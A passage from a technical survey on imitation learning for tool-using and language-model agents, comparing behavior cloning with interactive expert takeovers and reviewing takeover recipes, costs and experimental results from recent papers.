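- In the hard regime, the learner also reaches states that the demonstrations never include. The loss can then grow as T²ε unless the expert labels those states.

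For the Goldilocks regime they propose ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts), which needs a simulator but no further help from the expert. One version runs the learner in the simulator to see which states it visits, then gives demonstrations from those states more weight in training. If the weights are accurate, the bound on the loss falls to uTε, the same as with interaction. A coding agent can use a disposable copy of the repository as its simulator. But an expert's demonstrations will hardly ever contain a long transcript full of the agent's own mistakes, so the agent probably belongs in the hard regime.

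Spencer and colleagues also found that standard benchmarks fall in the easy regime. With 25 demonstrations, behavior cloning nearly matched the expert on Walker2d (5,349 against 5,496) and slightly outscored it on HalfCheetah. The flat curves Foster and colleagues measured on Walker2d are therefore weak evidence about harder tasks. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), which studies partially observable problems, likewise concludes that a learner's inability to represent the expert may be a more fundamental cause of compounding errors than a shortage of data.

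Interaction can also reduce what the learner has to represent. Foster and colleagues give a two-step example in which the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but a simple second action can repair any first choice. DAgger can learn just the repair, while behavior cloning has to copy the pattern. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) extend this idea in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* with an algorithm called OVI. Its learner must be able to represent the expected reward after each action if the expert then continues, which can be simpler than the expert's policy. OVI uses single labels from the learner's own states, and they prove that no method limited to demonstrations can match its guarantee in general. In their experiments, OVI's lead over DAgger and behavior cloning was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. However, the guarantee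 requires a very large number of labels, which grows with at least the fifth power of T.

Interaction may also help more than extra demonstrations when the expert has information that the learner lacks. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports meaningful gains from DAgger mainly when the expert knew how uncertain events would turn out. With two experts that lacked this knowledge, the gains were marginal, and for one of them interaction more than doubled the training time.

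Evidence from language models is mixed. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) varies who writes the training text for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on scientific, medical and arithmetic reasoning. With forward KL, results were strong regardless of who wrote the text, but text written by the learner helped on harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle. These tasks don't test recovery from mistakes in a long series of tool calls.

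### Continuous actions

The guarantee for log-loss behavior cloning depends on how many episodes the learner completes without disagreeing with the expert. A robot that outputs a steering angle almost never matches the expert's angle exactly, so it disagrees at the first step of almost every episode and the guarantee gives no useful bound. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that small errors can grow exponentially with continuous actions. They measure data by the number of demonstrations and assume a consistent expert whose actions vary smoothly with the state.

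In some problems, any smooth learner without state-dependent randomness has an error over T steps of its own rollouts that is at least proportional to 1.05^T times the best achievable error on the expert's states, up to a fixed cap. This is true even if disturbances die out by themselves. Over 100 steps, the factor 1.05^T is about 130. If the system is unstable without control, the factor can be 2^T for every method that learns from demonstrations alone.

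A simplified version of their argument has one position x, which should stay at 0. The next position is either ρx + a or −ρx + a, where a is the action and ρ is greater than 1. The demonstrations stay at 0, so they don't reveal which rule applies. If the learner responds to an error with a = kx, each step multiplies the error by |k + ρ| under one rule and |k − ρ| under the other, and at least one of these is ρ or more. A single expert action from a position other than 0 would show which rule applies, since the expert cancels the drift. The theorems don't cover labels or takeovers, so they don't establish how much interaction would help in general.

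Some remedies for compounding errors don't need interaction. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learner can limit these errors by committing to several actions at a time, provided that the system is stable without feedback. Another remedy in the paper is to add noise while the expert acts, so that the demonstrations include small corrections. Language models choose from a finite set of tokens, so the exponential lower bounds don't carry over to them directly.

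### Which conditions favor interaction

| Conditions | What counts as cost | What theory favors | Expert help covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner can represent the expert; one network for all steps | Episodes | Demonstrations, if cheaper; interaction has no general advantage | Labels and takeovers |
| Learner can represent the expert; separate policy per step; u well below R | Episodes | Interaction | Labels |
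| Learner can represent a consistent expert; C well below R/u | Labels; rollouts are free | Interaction | Single labels |
| The same, but C well above R/u | Labels; rollouts are free | Demonstrations | Single labels |
| Untrained learner fails early; demonstrations omit a recoverable state | Labels; rollouts are free | Demonstrations, then interaction | Single labels |
| Learner can't represent the expert; demonstrations cover its states; simulator available | Nothing; data are unlimited | Reweighted demonstrations | None needed |
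| Learner can't represent the expert; demonstrations omit some of its states | Nothing; data are unlimited | Interaction, if recovery is cheap | Labels |
| Continuous actions in an unstable system | Demonstrations | Silent on interaction; demonstrations alone can fail | None |
| Takeovers of several steps, with a price for rollouts | Expert steps and rollouts | Silent | None |

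## Running a takeover rollout and building the training set

Theory offers little guidance on takeovers of a few steps, so developers have settled the details largely by experiment. Their procedures share an outline:

```
train a first learner on full demonstrations
for each round:
    for each task, n times:
        start the environment and the history
        the learner acts until the switch step
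        convert the history to the expert's format
        for up to K steps, while the task is unfinished:
            the expert chooses an action
            save the pair (history, expert action)
            the environment executes the action
            append the action and its result to the history
        then do one of the following:
            return: the learner resumes; the expert may take over again
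            stop:   the rollout ends here
            finish: the expert keeps control until the task ends
    filter the saved pairs and add them to the dataset
    retrain the learner
```

Developers begin with full demonstrations to avoid a cold start like Stagger's. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) gives another reason. Some language models write their whole answer in a single pass, so they must learn to alternate between reasoning and acting before they can explore a task while an expert corrects them.

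### Return, stop or finish

In the running example, the expert takes over at turn 20 and has found the right file by turn 24. Up to then, all three endings produce the same five pairs of history and expert action. They differ in what happens at turn 25.

If the rollout stops, the dataset gains only those five pairs. Nobody writes a patch, so no test result shows whether the expert's five turns were good. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stop rollouts this way in *Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States*. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, their learner acts for 10 turns and the expert for up to 5 more. Episodes in both can last 30 turns, so the expert never acts in turns 16 to 30.

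If the learner regains control, it resumes with the right file in its history. It may then write a faulty patch, and a second takeover can show how to repair it. Returning control therefore yields data about later parts of the task that a weak learner seldom reaches alone. The episode also gets a final test result, but this reflects the learner's work as well as the expert's, so the tests may fail even after a good takeover.

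If the expert finishes the episode, it might submit a patch at turn 40. The dataset then gains 21 pairs, and the unit tests show whether they led to a solution. Lauffer and colleagues let the expert finish partly to get that test result. However, the learner alone produced the history for only the first of the 21 pairs.

### How much of the episode the expert controls

Suppose that after each learner turn there is a probability p that the expert takes over for K turns and then returns control. On average, 1/p learner turns separate one takeover from the next, so in the long run the expert's share of the turns is

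K / (1/p + K) = pK / (1 + pK).

With p = 0.05 and K = 5, the share is 0.25/1.25, or 20%. It is below pK = 25% because no new takeover can start while the expert is acting.

In a 60-turn episode, the expected number of turns before the first takeover is

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95⁵⁹ = (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) / 0.05 ≈ 19.

Over the whole episode, the learner acts on about 48 turns and the expert on nearly 12. About 29 of the learner's turns come after the expert has already helped. In those turns, the learner acts from states the expert prepared, with the right file open and perhaps a wrong theory of the bug corrected. A deployed learner gets no such help, so these data are only partly on-policy.

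The expert acts in states that are further from the learner's own. An average episode has 2.4 takeovers, and only the first action of the first takeover can follow a history that the learner produced alone. On average, that is fewer than one of the episode's roughly 12 expert actions, or about 8%. If the rollout stops after its first five-turn takeover, the share is 20%. These percentages probably overstate the problem, since a history with a few expert turns long ago may resemble what the learner will write once it has improved.

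A lower p lets the learner act alone for longer but wastes more rollouts. With p = 0.01, the learner acts for 45 turns on average before the first takeover, and more than half of the episodes contain no takeover.

Recipes that make an independent random choice between the expert and the learner at each turn often reduce the expert's share over time. The DAgger code in the open-source imitation library lowers β, the probability that the expert acts, from 1 to 0 over 15 rounds by default. RLinf's *DAgger for Embodied Policies*, a guide to training simulated robots, describes a schedule with a floor of 0.05. Li and colleagues keep β at 0.6 for the last three of their five rounds. At that level, the learner completes an average of two-thirds of a turn before the expert first acts. Neither floor meets the condition for DAgger's guarantee, which requires the average of β to tend to zero.

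### Switching live or restoring an earlier state

The simplest way to hand over a task is to switch from the learner to the expert live, in the same running environment. The developer chooses the switch step before the rollout starts, and the expert takes over when the learner reaches it. Lauffer and colleagues do this, but they must discard the rollout if the learner submits its patch before the switch step.

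A developer may instead want to see the whole rollout first, perhaps to use only rollouts that failed. The expert then has to start from a state that no longer exists. The developer can recreate it by starting a fresh copy of the environment and replaying the learner's actions. To resume at turn 20, the program executes the tool calls from turns 1 to 19 again, including any slow builds and tests. Replay also works only if each command has the same effect as before, which may not happen if a test uses random numbers or a command downloads the newest version of a package. The expert would then read a transcript that doesn't match the disk.

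The other remedy is a snapshot, a saved copy of the environment that a program can restore later. Copying the files isn't always enough, because the agent may have left a debugger or a web server running. *Planarian* (2026) describes snapshots taken between tool calls that cover local files, running processes and the affected state of remote services. A system that saves only files must relaunch each tool from scratch. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) reports that this takes a lot of time and memory, and proposes live forking, which clones the running session.

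*DeltaBox* (2026) reduces rollback to milliseconds in the best case, and it hides the delay from saving state by doing it while the agent waits for the language model's next response. It can also start many copies from one point in the middle of a rollout. These systems were designed for search and exploration, but starting copies this way would also let an expert try several continuations from one of the learner's mistakes.

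*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* combines live switching with restoring. The program draws a tentative switch step between 1 and the turn limit. If the learner is still running at that step, the program switches live. If the learner has already finished, the program picks a random turn from the completed rollout and restores that turn.

For example, suppose the limit is 60 turns and the learner always finishes after 40. Two-thirds of the draws lead to a live switch. Each of the 40 turns is chosen with probability

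1/60 + (1/3)(1/40) = 1/40,

exactly as if the program had waited for every rollout to end and then picked a turn at random. The learner produces about 26 turns per rollout instead of 40, and only a third of the rollouts need restoring. If every rollout lasted the full 60 turns, none would need restoring and the learner would produce about half as many turns. The shortcut doesn't work for a recipe that uses only failed rollouts, since the developer has to see how each one ends.

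Some mistakes end the episode before an expert can take over. One of the paper's tests was HotpotQA, in which the agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia. In the original software, a badly formatted tool call ended the episode. The researchers changed it to return an error message and use up a turn, so that the agent could try again. Without this change, the data could not have included a recovery from a formatting error.

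### Giving the expert a history it can use

The expert also needs the learner's transcript, but the two models may use different instructions and tool formats. One might open a file with an "open" command, and the other with a "view" command that takes a range of lines. When Lauffer and colleagues switch models, they rewrite the system prompt, the problem statement and the earlier tool calls in the expert's format. They don't tell the expert that another model wrote the earlier turns. Before training, they convert the trajectory to the learner's format. Li and colleagues store every trajectory in a neutral form and convert it to the format of whichever model needs it.

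The expert and learner may also divide text into tokens differently. Wang and colleagues take the expert's output as plain text and retokenize it for the learner, which can change the number of tokens. To leave room for this, the ALFWorld experiments in *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* used a maximum training length 512 tokens above the rollout limit.

Handing control to the expert should not change the task. The same paper gives the expert the learner's history and remaining turn budget, so an expert who takes over at turn 20 of 60 has 41 turns left, including turn 20. With a fresh budget, the expert could demonstrate recoveries that the learner doesn't have enough turns to carry out.

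### Why the expert replaces whole turns

For agents that use tools, the environment changes only when the learner completes an action, and later states depend on that action and the observation it triggers. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* therefore switches models only between turns, although the expert could in principle replace single tokens, such as one wrong word in a file name. *ATOD* (2026) similarly argues that tokens are a poor unit for distributing training signals across an interaction.

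If the expert took over in the middle of a turn, it would have to continue the learner's reasoning. If the learner had just written three sentences arguing for the wrong file as the source of a bug, an expert that could change only the file name would produce a turn whose reasoning contradicts its action. An expert that takes the whole next turn can explain why the earlier theory was wrong and then act on that explanation.

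The argument doesn't apply to problems without an environment. For puzzles that a model solves in one long text, Wang and colleagues let the learner write 4,096 tokens. The expert then takes over, wherever the learner is in its reasoning, and writes up to 1,024 more.

### Choosing what the learner trains on

A takeover transcript contains text from the learner, the expert and the environment. The usual choice is to train only on the expert's actions and mask the rest, which stays in the input. If the expert takes over at turn t and the developer keeps m of its actions, the loss is

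−Σ_{j=0}^{m−1} log π(a*_{t+j} | h_{t+j−1}),

where a* is an expert action, h is the history before it and π is the learner's policy. In the running example, the learner reads its 12 turns about the wrong file as input, but training makes only the expert's actions at turns 20 to 24 more likely.

A developer can also have the expert label the turns on which the learner acts, as in the original DAgger. The imitation library saves the expert's action at every step, whoever acted. RLinf can do the same or save only the steps on which the expert acted. For a 60-turn episode with p = 0.05 and K = 5, full labeling raises the number of examples from about 12 to 60 but requires an expert call on every turn.

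Labels on learner turns also complicate training. During a takeover, each expert action is followed by its own result, so one pass through the transcript can train on every expert action. At turn 14, the label might be a search, but the transcript continues with the result of the learner's own action, another chunk of the wrong file. Li and colleagues, who label every turn, pack examples that share a history into one sequence and use a mask that gives the same gradient as training on them separately.

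*On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* trains on every turn without extra labels. It uses forward KL on the expert's turns and reverse KL on the learner's, so it needs the expert's token probabilities.

Success filtering keeps only trajectories that pass a final check. This filter cannot be used if the rollout stops after K steps, and Wang and colleagues keep every takeover. A developer could instead let the expert finish, check the result and keep only the first few expert steps. But this takes as much expert work as a full continuation, and the filter also removes many states from which even the expert tends to fail. Some tasks, including the command-line training tasks in *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, have no automatic check, so a weaker filter may be the only option. Li and colleagues have unit tests but require only that the agent submit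 a valid patch, whether or not it works.

Many developers mix takeovers with full demonstrations, partly because short takeovers rarely cover the start of a task. If the switch step is equally likely to be any turn of a 40-turn rollout, only one takeover in 40 includes the expert's choice for turn 1. Lauffer and colleagues trained their larger model on equal numbers of takeovers and demonstrations. For its command-line agent, *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* pairs 760 takeovers with 760 demonstrations of the same tasks. It trains the original base model on both, instead of continuing to train the learner that made the mistakes.

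### Keeping or discarding old rounds

Like the original DAgger, the imitation library keeps the data from every round, but an improved learner may no longer make the mistakes in the early data. RLinf instead trains on a rolling window of recent data. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) compares training data for language-model agents over eight rounds, and after each round it replaces all the data that depends on the learner. It keeps the same three expert demonstrations per task because those don't change when the learner does.

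Wang and colleagues collect new learner turns for each update. Waiting for the expert would leave the learner's processors idle, so the learner starts the next batch while the expert continues the current one. As a result, the learner's part of a rollout may come from a policy that is up to three updates old. On their reasoning problems, this overlap cut total training time by 23.8%.

At the other extreme, a developer can collect takeovers once and train on them for several passes. This takes fewer resources and is easier to run, but the data match the learner less well as training proceeds. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest collecting takeovers in several rounds to address it.

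### Six settings that describe a recipe

Because published methods combine these choices in different ways, their results are hard to compare. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* describes a recipe with six settings:

- the rule for choosing the switch step
- a filter that applies before the expert acts, such as "the learner failed"
- a filter that applies afterward, such as "the expert succeeded"
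- K_i, the maximum number of steps the expert generates
- K_tr, the maximum number of those steps that the developer keeps for training
- n, the number of tries per task

Only the first filter saves expert time, because it rejects rollouts before the developer calls the expert, while the second rejects them after the expert has done the work. Similarly, lowering K_i saves expert time, while lowering K_tr alone only makes the training set smaller.

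| Recipe | Switch step | Filter before | Filter after | Steps generated, K_i | Steps kept, K_tr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full demonstrations | Turn 1 | None | None | Whole task | All |
| Short takeovers in *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* | Random turn of the rollout | None | None | 1 to 5 | All |
| Failed rollouts only, same paper | Random turn of the rollout | Learner failed | Expert succeeded | To the end | First few or all |
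| Wang and colleagues | After 5 or 10 learner turns | None | None | Up to 5 | All |
| Lauffer and colleagues | Random, within the first 31 turns | None | Tests pass, no repetitive loops | To the end | All |
| *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* | Where the expert finds the first error | Learner failed | None | 1 | 1 |

The number of tries varies widely even within one paper. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* uses three per question in HotpotQA, one per command-line task, and 64 per task in ALFWorld, where it has only 32 training tasks. It doesn't replace rejected tries, so a stricter filter leaves a smaller dataset.

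The six settings assume that the rollout ends with the expert's last step and that the developer collects data only once. A recipe that returns control to the learner also needs a setting for what happens after K steps, and a recipe with several rounds of collection needs a rule for handling old data. Without the setting for returning control, two recipes with K_i = 5 could look identical although one yields five expert actions per rollout and the other about 12, most of them in states that the expert helped to create.

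## Short takeovers of fixed length: gains and costs

The takeover length K determines how much of each recovery the learner sees and how many of the learner's mistakes a given budget covers. A single expert turn records only the first reaction to a mistake. If the expert finishes the task, most of its turns start from states created by its own actions. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* compares both extremes with takeovers of two, three and five turns. In its short takeovers, the rollout ends after the expert's K turns, so the learner never resumes.

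### What an expert turn costs

Companies that sell access to language models charge for each token a model reads (input) and each token it writes (output). They give a discount on cached input, which is text the model already processed in a recent call. The paper estimates the expert's total cost as

C = p_in · (N_in − N_cache) + p_cache · N_cache + p_out · N_out.

Here N_in is the number of input tokens, including cached ones, N_cache is the number of cached input tokens, N_out is the number of output tokens, and each p is a price per token. The total covers every expert call, including those whose results the developer later filters out. Major providers typically charge four to five times as much for output as for uncached input, and about a tenth of the uncached price for cached input.

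In this example, the unit of cost is the price of one uncached input token, a cached input token costs 0.1, and an output token costs 5. The coding agent's history is 20,000 tokens long when the expert takes over at turn 20, and each turn adds 500 tokens of output and 500 of observation. The expert has not read this history before, so its first turn costs 20,000 + 5 · 500 = 22,500. Its second turn has 21,000 input tokens and costs 5,500: 2,000 for the 20,000 cached tokens, 1,000 for the 1,000 new ones and 2,500 for the output. (The formula treats only the previous call's input as cached, so the developer pays full price for the expert to reread its own last answer.) The next three turns cost 5,600, 5,700 and 5,800. Five consecutive turns cost 45,100, or 9,020 each, while one turn on each of five such histories would cost 112,500 in total.

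Most of this saving comes early. The average per turn is 14,000 for a two-turn takeover and 11,200 for a three-turn one, and it is lowest, at 7,200, for 18 or 19 turns. Beyond that, the history is so long that each new turn costs more than the average, even at the cached price.

Full demonstrations use fewer tokens per turn because they start with almost no history. If the task description has 1,000 tokens, a 40-turn demonstration uses 218,000 tokens, or 5,450 per turn. A turn in a five-turn takeover uses about 1.7 times as many, so the learner has to learn at least 1.7 times as much from it for the takeover to be worthwhile.

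### Three tests of takeover length

The researchers tested takeovers on three kinds of tasks. In the table, the number before each B is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| | HotpotQA | Terminal tasks | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer questions by searching Wikipedia | Work at a Linux command line | Do household chores in a text simulation |
| Turn limit in training data | 5 | 32 | 50 |
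| Learner | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
| Expert | Qwen3-235B | GLM-4.6 | Qwen3-8B, after reinforcement learning on ALFWorld |
| Demonstrations for the first learner | 1,000 | 1,520 | 1,024 |
| Unfiltered takeovers | 3,000 | 760 | 2,048 |
| Test tasks | 7,405 | 70 | 134 |

For comparison, they also trained learners without takeovers on more demonstrations, up to 4,000 for HotpotQA, 15,209 for the terminal tasks and 2,048 for ALFWorld. The next table, calculated from the paper's pairwise comparisons, shows the gain over the first learner in percentage points and the expert's total cost, including the first demonstrations. Costs are scaled so that takeovers to the end of the task cost 100.

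| Added data | HotpotQA gain | Cost | Terminal gain | Cost | ALFWorld gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert turn | +1.1 | 67 | −0.1 | 71 | −0.6 | 59 |
| Up to two turns | +1.6 | 86 | – | – | – | – |
| Up to three turns | +1.7 | 96 | +7.7 | 78 | +0.1 | 70 |
| Up to five turns | – | – | – | – | +2.2 | 78 |
| Expert finishes | +1.6 | 100 | +8.2 | 100 | +4.0 | 100 |
| Best result from more demonstrations | +1.1 | 108 | +2.2 | 453 | +2.8 | 105 |

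The strongest evidence for short takeovers comes from the terminal tasks. The learner trained on three-turn takeovers solved 19.1% of them, against 13.6% for the best learner trained only on demonstrations, and its data cost 83% less. The test set had only 70 tasks, so the 95% confidence interval for this lead is wide, from 0.4 to 10.4 points. Adding more demonstrations also seems to have had little further benefit. Increasing their number from 1,520 to about 11,400 raised the score by only 2.2 points, and using all 15,209 gave a slightly lower score.

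On HotpotQA, two expert turns were enough to beat the best demonstration-only learner, at 20% lower cost. The difference is reliable because the test set is large, but it is only half a percentage point. In ALFWorld, only takeovers that ran to the end of the episode clearly improved on the first learner, and their 1.1-point lead over extra demonstrations could be chance. Five-turn takeovers used 22% fewer expert tokens than takeovers to the end and scored 1.8 points lower, which is also within the margin of error. Three-turn takeovers scored 3.8 points lower than takeovers to the end, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

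Single expert turns gave no measurable gain on the terminal tasks or in ALFWorld. One takeover from the terminal data suggests a reason. The task was to save a list of file names without the "./" prefix that some commands add. At turn 3 the learner restated this requirement in its plan, then ran a command that kept the prefix. The expert took over at turn 4, noticed the prefixes in the output and corrected the command. It checked the file and declared the task complete at turn 5, then gave the required confirmation at turn 6. With a single expert turn (K = 1), the learner would have seen the correction but not the check or the confirmation. The full demonstration of the same task uses the right command from the start, so it contains no correction.

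In ALFWorld, an agent may have to open several cupboards before it finds an object, so a three-turn takeover can end mid-search. The learner is also much smaller than in the other two tests. Either could explain why longer takeovers helped there, but the paper gives no rule for predicting the best takeover length K without trying several values.

Takeovers didn't replace demonstrations on the terminal tasks. Training on three-turn takeovers alone gave a score of 14.7%, while a set of about the same size, half takeovers and half demonstrations, gave 19.1%. With both halves cut to about 300 examples each, the mixed set scored 16.1% with three-turn takeovers and 18.0% with takeovers that ran to the end. Short takeovers may therefore be less useful when there are few of them, although differences of this size are uncertain with 70 tasks.

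The choice of when to stop training mattered more on HotpotQA than the choice of K. In 10 of 11 runs, the demonstration-only learners best predicted the expert's text in new demonstrations after one pass through the training data, but they answered the most questions correctly after three or more passes. Stopping when the predictions were best would have lowered their scores on the development questions by 2.1 to 6.7 points. Low error on the expert's states was thus a poor guide to how well the learner would do on its own, as the theory of covariate shift would suggest. Choosing checkpoints carelessly can therefore make a comparison of takeover recipes misleading.

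### Success filters and failed rollouts

The researchers also tested two filters on takeovers that ran to the end. The first kept only takeovers in which the expert succeeded. It shrank the training data by 33% on HotpotQA and 11% on ALFWorld but did not reduce expert cost. Accuracy changed by −0.3 and +1.2 points, respectively, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers left out the terminal tasks, which have no automatic check.

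The second recipe used the expert only when the learner had failed, and again kept only the expert's successes. This lowered total expert cost by 30% on HotpotQA and 42% in ALFWorld, and roughly halved the training data. Accuracy on HotpotQA was 0.5 points lower than with every takeover included, but discarding everything after the expert's third turn nearly eliminated that loss. In ALFWorld, cutting the takeovers after the fifth turn brought accuracy level with the unfiltered version.

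These cuts removed only about 2% of the training tokens. The researchers suspect that the longest takeovers come from tasks where even the expert struggled before succeeding, which would make the late turns poor examples. If so, a success filter doesn't guarantee good data, because a takeover can pass it after many unproductive turns.

Even when only failed rollouts get help, the expert must still finish each task so that a program can check the result. A developer could save more by limiting these takeovers to three turns and skipping the final check. The paper doesn't test this combination, which would still need a way to recognize the learner's failures.

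### Comparisons at equal computing cost

A developer with a first learner could also spend the budget on reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation. In a separate ALFWorld experiment, the researchers compared three-turn takeovers with on-policy distillation for a learner with 0.6 billion parameters. They measured compute in hours on an H100, a widely used AI chip.

| | H100-hours | Success in familiar layouts | Success in new layouts |
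|---|---|---|---|
| First learner | – | 69.8% | 71.5% |
| Takeovers, K = 3 | 0.67 | 82.7% | 77.2% |
| Distillation, one pass | 0.70 | 71.4% | 72.2% |
| Distillation, best of 12 passes | up to 9.9 | 73.0% | 72.9% |

This comparison somewhat favors takeovers, because the takeover run included 64 full demonstrations that the first learner had not used, while distillation got no extra data. Each method also had only one training run. The difference in hours partly reflects how busy the chips were, since takeover data come in large batches, while in distillation the chips often sit idle until the learner finishes new rollouts. The takeover run used about as many arithmetic operations as six passes of distillation, rather than one. Even so, distillation was still well behind after twelve passes.

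In a comparison with reinforcement learning on HotpotQA, single-turn takeovers brought the learner to 50.4% on a set of development questions, using the equivalent of 0.37 hours on a machine with eight H100s. GRPO, a common algorithm that compares several attempts at the same question, needed 1.67 hours to pass that score, and a variant called Dr. GRPO needed 2.09. Reinforcement learning had gained less than one point after using slightly more compute than the takeover run. The experiment measures how long reinforcement learning takes to catch up, and doesn't show which method would eventually do best.

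Reinforcement learning can also follow training on takeovers. An earlier version of *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* reports that learners trained on takeovers improved faster in the early stages of later reinforcement learning. On the terminal tasks, three-turn takeovers reached 19.1%, compared with the 16.7% that the researchers measured for a learner trained on all 15,209 demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning.

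### Returning control after three paragraphs

*Pass the Baton* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents Relay-OPD, a method that combines takeovers with on-policy distillation on mathematics problems. The learner resumes after a takeover. Each solution is one long text written without tools, so a takeover changes only the text the learner continues from.

The trigger compares the two models' predictions at each token. The expert takes over if its most likely next token is a word such as "wait", "but" or "however" and no such word is among the learner's five most likely tokens. These are points where the expert would start to revise the reasoning but the learner would continue it. The expert writes the trigger word and three more paragraphs, about 70 tokens in total, and then the learner resumes. The rollout ends after a second takeover, so the learner gets control back at most once.

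In one problem, a customer must spend exactly 50 ringgit on apples at 3 ringgit each, mangoes at 4 and papayas at 5, buying at least one of each and as many fruits as possible. The learner bought 15 apples and concluded that the remaining 5 ringgit would cover both a mango and a papaya. Without the takeover, its most likely next word was "So", and it went on to the wrong answer, 17. The expert gave "But" a probability of 74% and wrote that the two fruits cost 9 ringgit together. The learner then resumed and found the correct answer of 15 fruits, with 12 apples, one mango and two papayas.

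Before training, Xu and colleagues measured how often takeovers of different lengths rescue a solution. They used 128 problems, a learner with 1.7 billion parameters and an expert with 4 billion.

| Expert text at each trigger | Share of tokens from the expert | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 27.73% |
| The trigger word only | 0.35% | 34.96% |
| Trigger word and three paragraphs | 17.52% | 41.99% |
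| Trigger word and six paragraphs | 28.52% | 43.55% |
| Expert writes everything | 100% | 60.55% |

An expert takeover of a single word closed 22% of the accuracy gap between the learner and the expert. A takeover of three paragraphs closed 43%, and three more paragraphs added only another 5%. Even long takeovers left accuracy far below what the expert achieves alone, so the expert is evidently less effective when it has to work from the learner's text.

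Accuracy fell from 41.99% to 33.98% when the expert let some triggers pass before each three-paragraph takeover, and to 29.49% when the delay was longer. Xu and colleagues conclude that late takeovers help less because the learner's text increasingly influences the expert. But skipping triggers presumably also meant fewer takeovers, so the delay may not account for the whole drop.

They then trained learners with Relay-OPD and tested them without help on eight mathematics benchmarks. The 1.7-billion-parameter learner started at an average of 24.84%. Ordinary on-policy distillation raised this to 41.23%, and Relay-OPD raised it to 46.96% with training texts half as long. Much of this advantage comes from stopping early, since distillation that cut every text off at 4,096 tokens reached 45.47%. With a 0.6-billion-parameter learner, Relay-OPD beat this cutoff by only 0.6 points.

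Further tests with the larger learner separate the effects of stopping the rollout, adding expert text and returning control to the learner. Stopping at the first trigger, with no expert text, gave an average score of 43.48%. Adding one three-paragraph takeover before the stop raised it to 46.25%. Letting the learner resume until a second takeover added 0.7 points, but allowing four takeovers lowered the score to 44.01%. The expert's text therefore accounts for more of the gain than returning control does.

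Takeover length had a similar effect in training. With up to two takeovers, the average rose from 44.31% for the trigger word alone to 46.96% for three paragraphs and 47.10% for four, then fell to 46.47% for five. The last three results are too close to show which length is best. As the learner improved, the expert's share of the training text fell from about 13% at first to 2–3% after some 20 updates.

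### A null result with the same models

*How Much Do Teacher Bridges Matter in Interleaved On-Policy Distillation?* (Chen, Yao and Kong, 2026) found no clear benefit from short expert segments, although it used the same expert and 1.7-billion-parameter learner. In the main experiment, the learner wrote the first paragraph of a mathematics solution, the expert wrote the next and the learner wrote the rest. The study compared training on all the text with training that used the expert's paragraph only as context.

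The choice made almost no difference to accuracy, which rose from 44.9% to about 50% either way. The expert's paragraph was only 2.7% of the text and barely changed the direction of the training updates. In a follow-up with 512 test questions, learners trained with an expert paragraph as context scored 0.9 points higher than learners trained only on their own text (95% confidence interval −1.5 to +3.2).

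Chen and colleagues then moved the takeover to a more promising point, the paragraph in each of the learner's wrong solutions where its predictions differed most from the expert's. A short expert segment there, typically about 80 tokens, led to a correct answer in 91 of 384 cases, compared with 66 when the learner tried again from the same point. But training on the solutions with expert help, again using the expert's text only as context, raised accuracy by 3.1 points, compared with 6.2 for training on the learner's own attempts.

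In this pilot, also training on the expert's words seemed to help, with a gain of 7.9 points, but a larger replication did not confirm this. Training on the expert's words gave results 0.6 points lower than using them only as context, and giving those words four times the weight made no measurable difference. Longer segments of about 530 tokens rescued 164 of 512 failed solutions, compared with 104 for the short ones, but learners trained with the longer segments as context did no better.

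Rescuing a solution thus differs from teaching the learner. Xu and colleagues' experiment with different takeover lengths measures rescues, so their results after training are better evidence for choosing K.

The null result has limits. Most of the learners received only four training updates, on 128 solutions in total. After eight updates, they increasingly failed to stop writing, and 184 of 512 answers hit the length limit. Even the four-update learners seemed to work normally only because the tests ran in a 16-bit number format, which rounds away most of the small weight changes from training. In full precision, the eight learners that Chen and colleagues checked hit the limit on 76 to 92 of 128 questions. Random weight changes as large as those from training also raised accuracy by 2.5 points, though this could be chance.

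Relay-OPD had far more training, with its best 1.7-billion-parameter learner coming after 35 updates on 128 problems each. It also stops the rollout after the second takeover, while Chen and colleagues let the learner write to the end, so their training text contained more of the learner's later writing. Because of these differences, their results don't refute Relay-OPD, but they show that a short segment of expert text is not enough by itself to produce a gain.

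The agent experiments differ in what the learner trains on. In on-policy distillation, the expert already scores every token the learner writes, so a one-paragraph takeover adds little to that feedback. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, which uses supervised training, the learner trains only on the expert's turns from a rollout. Those turns also produce new observations, such as a corrected file.

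### Why very short and very long takeovers lose

A single expert action often has little visible effect, because the outcome depends mostly on what happens next. Affinita, Xu and colleagues measured this in simulated control tasks in *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In their method, a random draw decides whether the expert or the learner acts in each block of k steps. If the expert's blocks earn clearly more reward than the learner's, the algorithm gives the expert a larger share of blocks. Otherwise it reduces the expert's share, eventually to zero.

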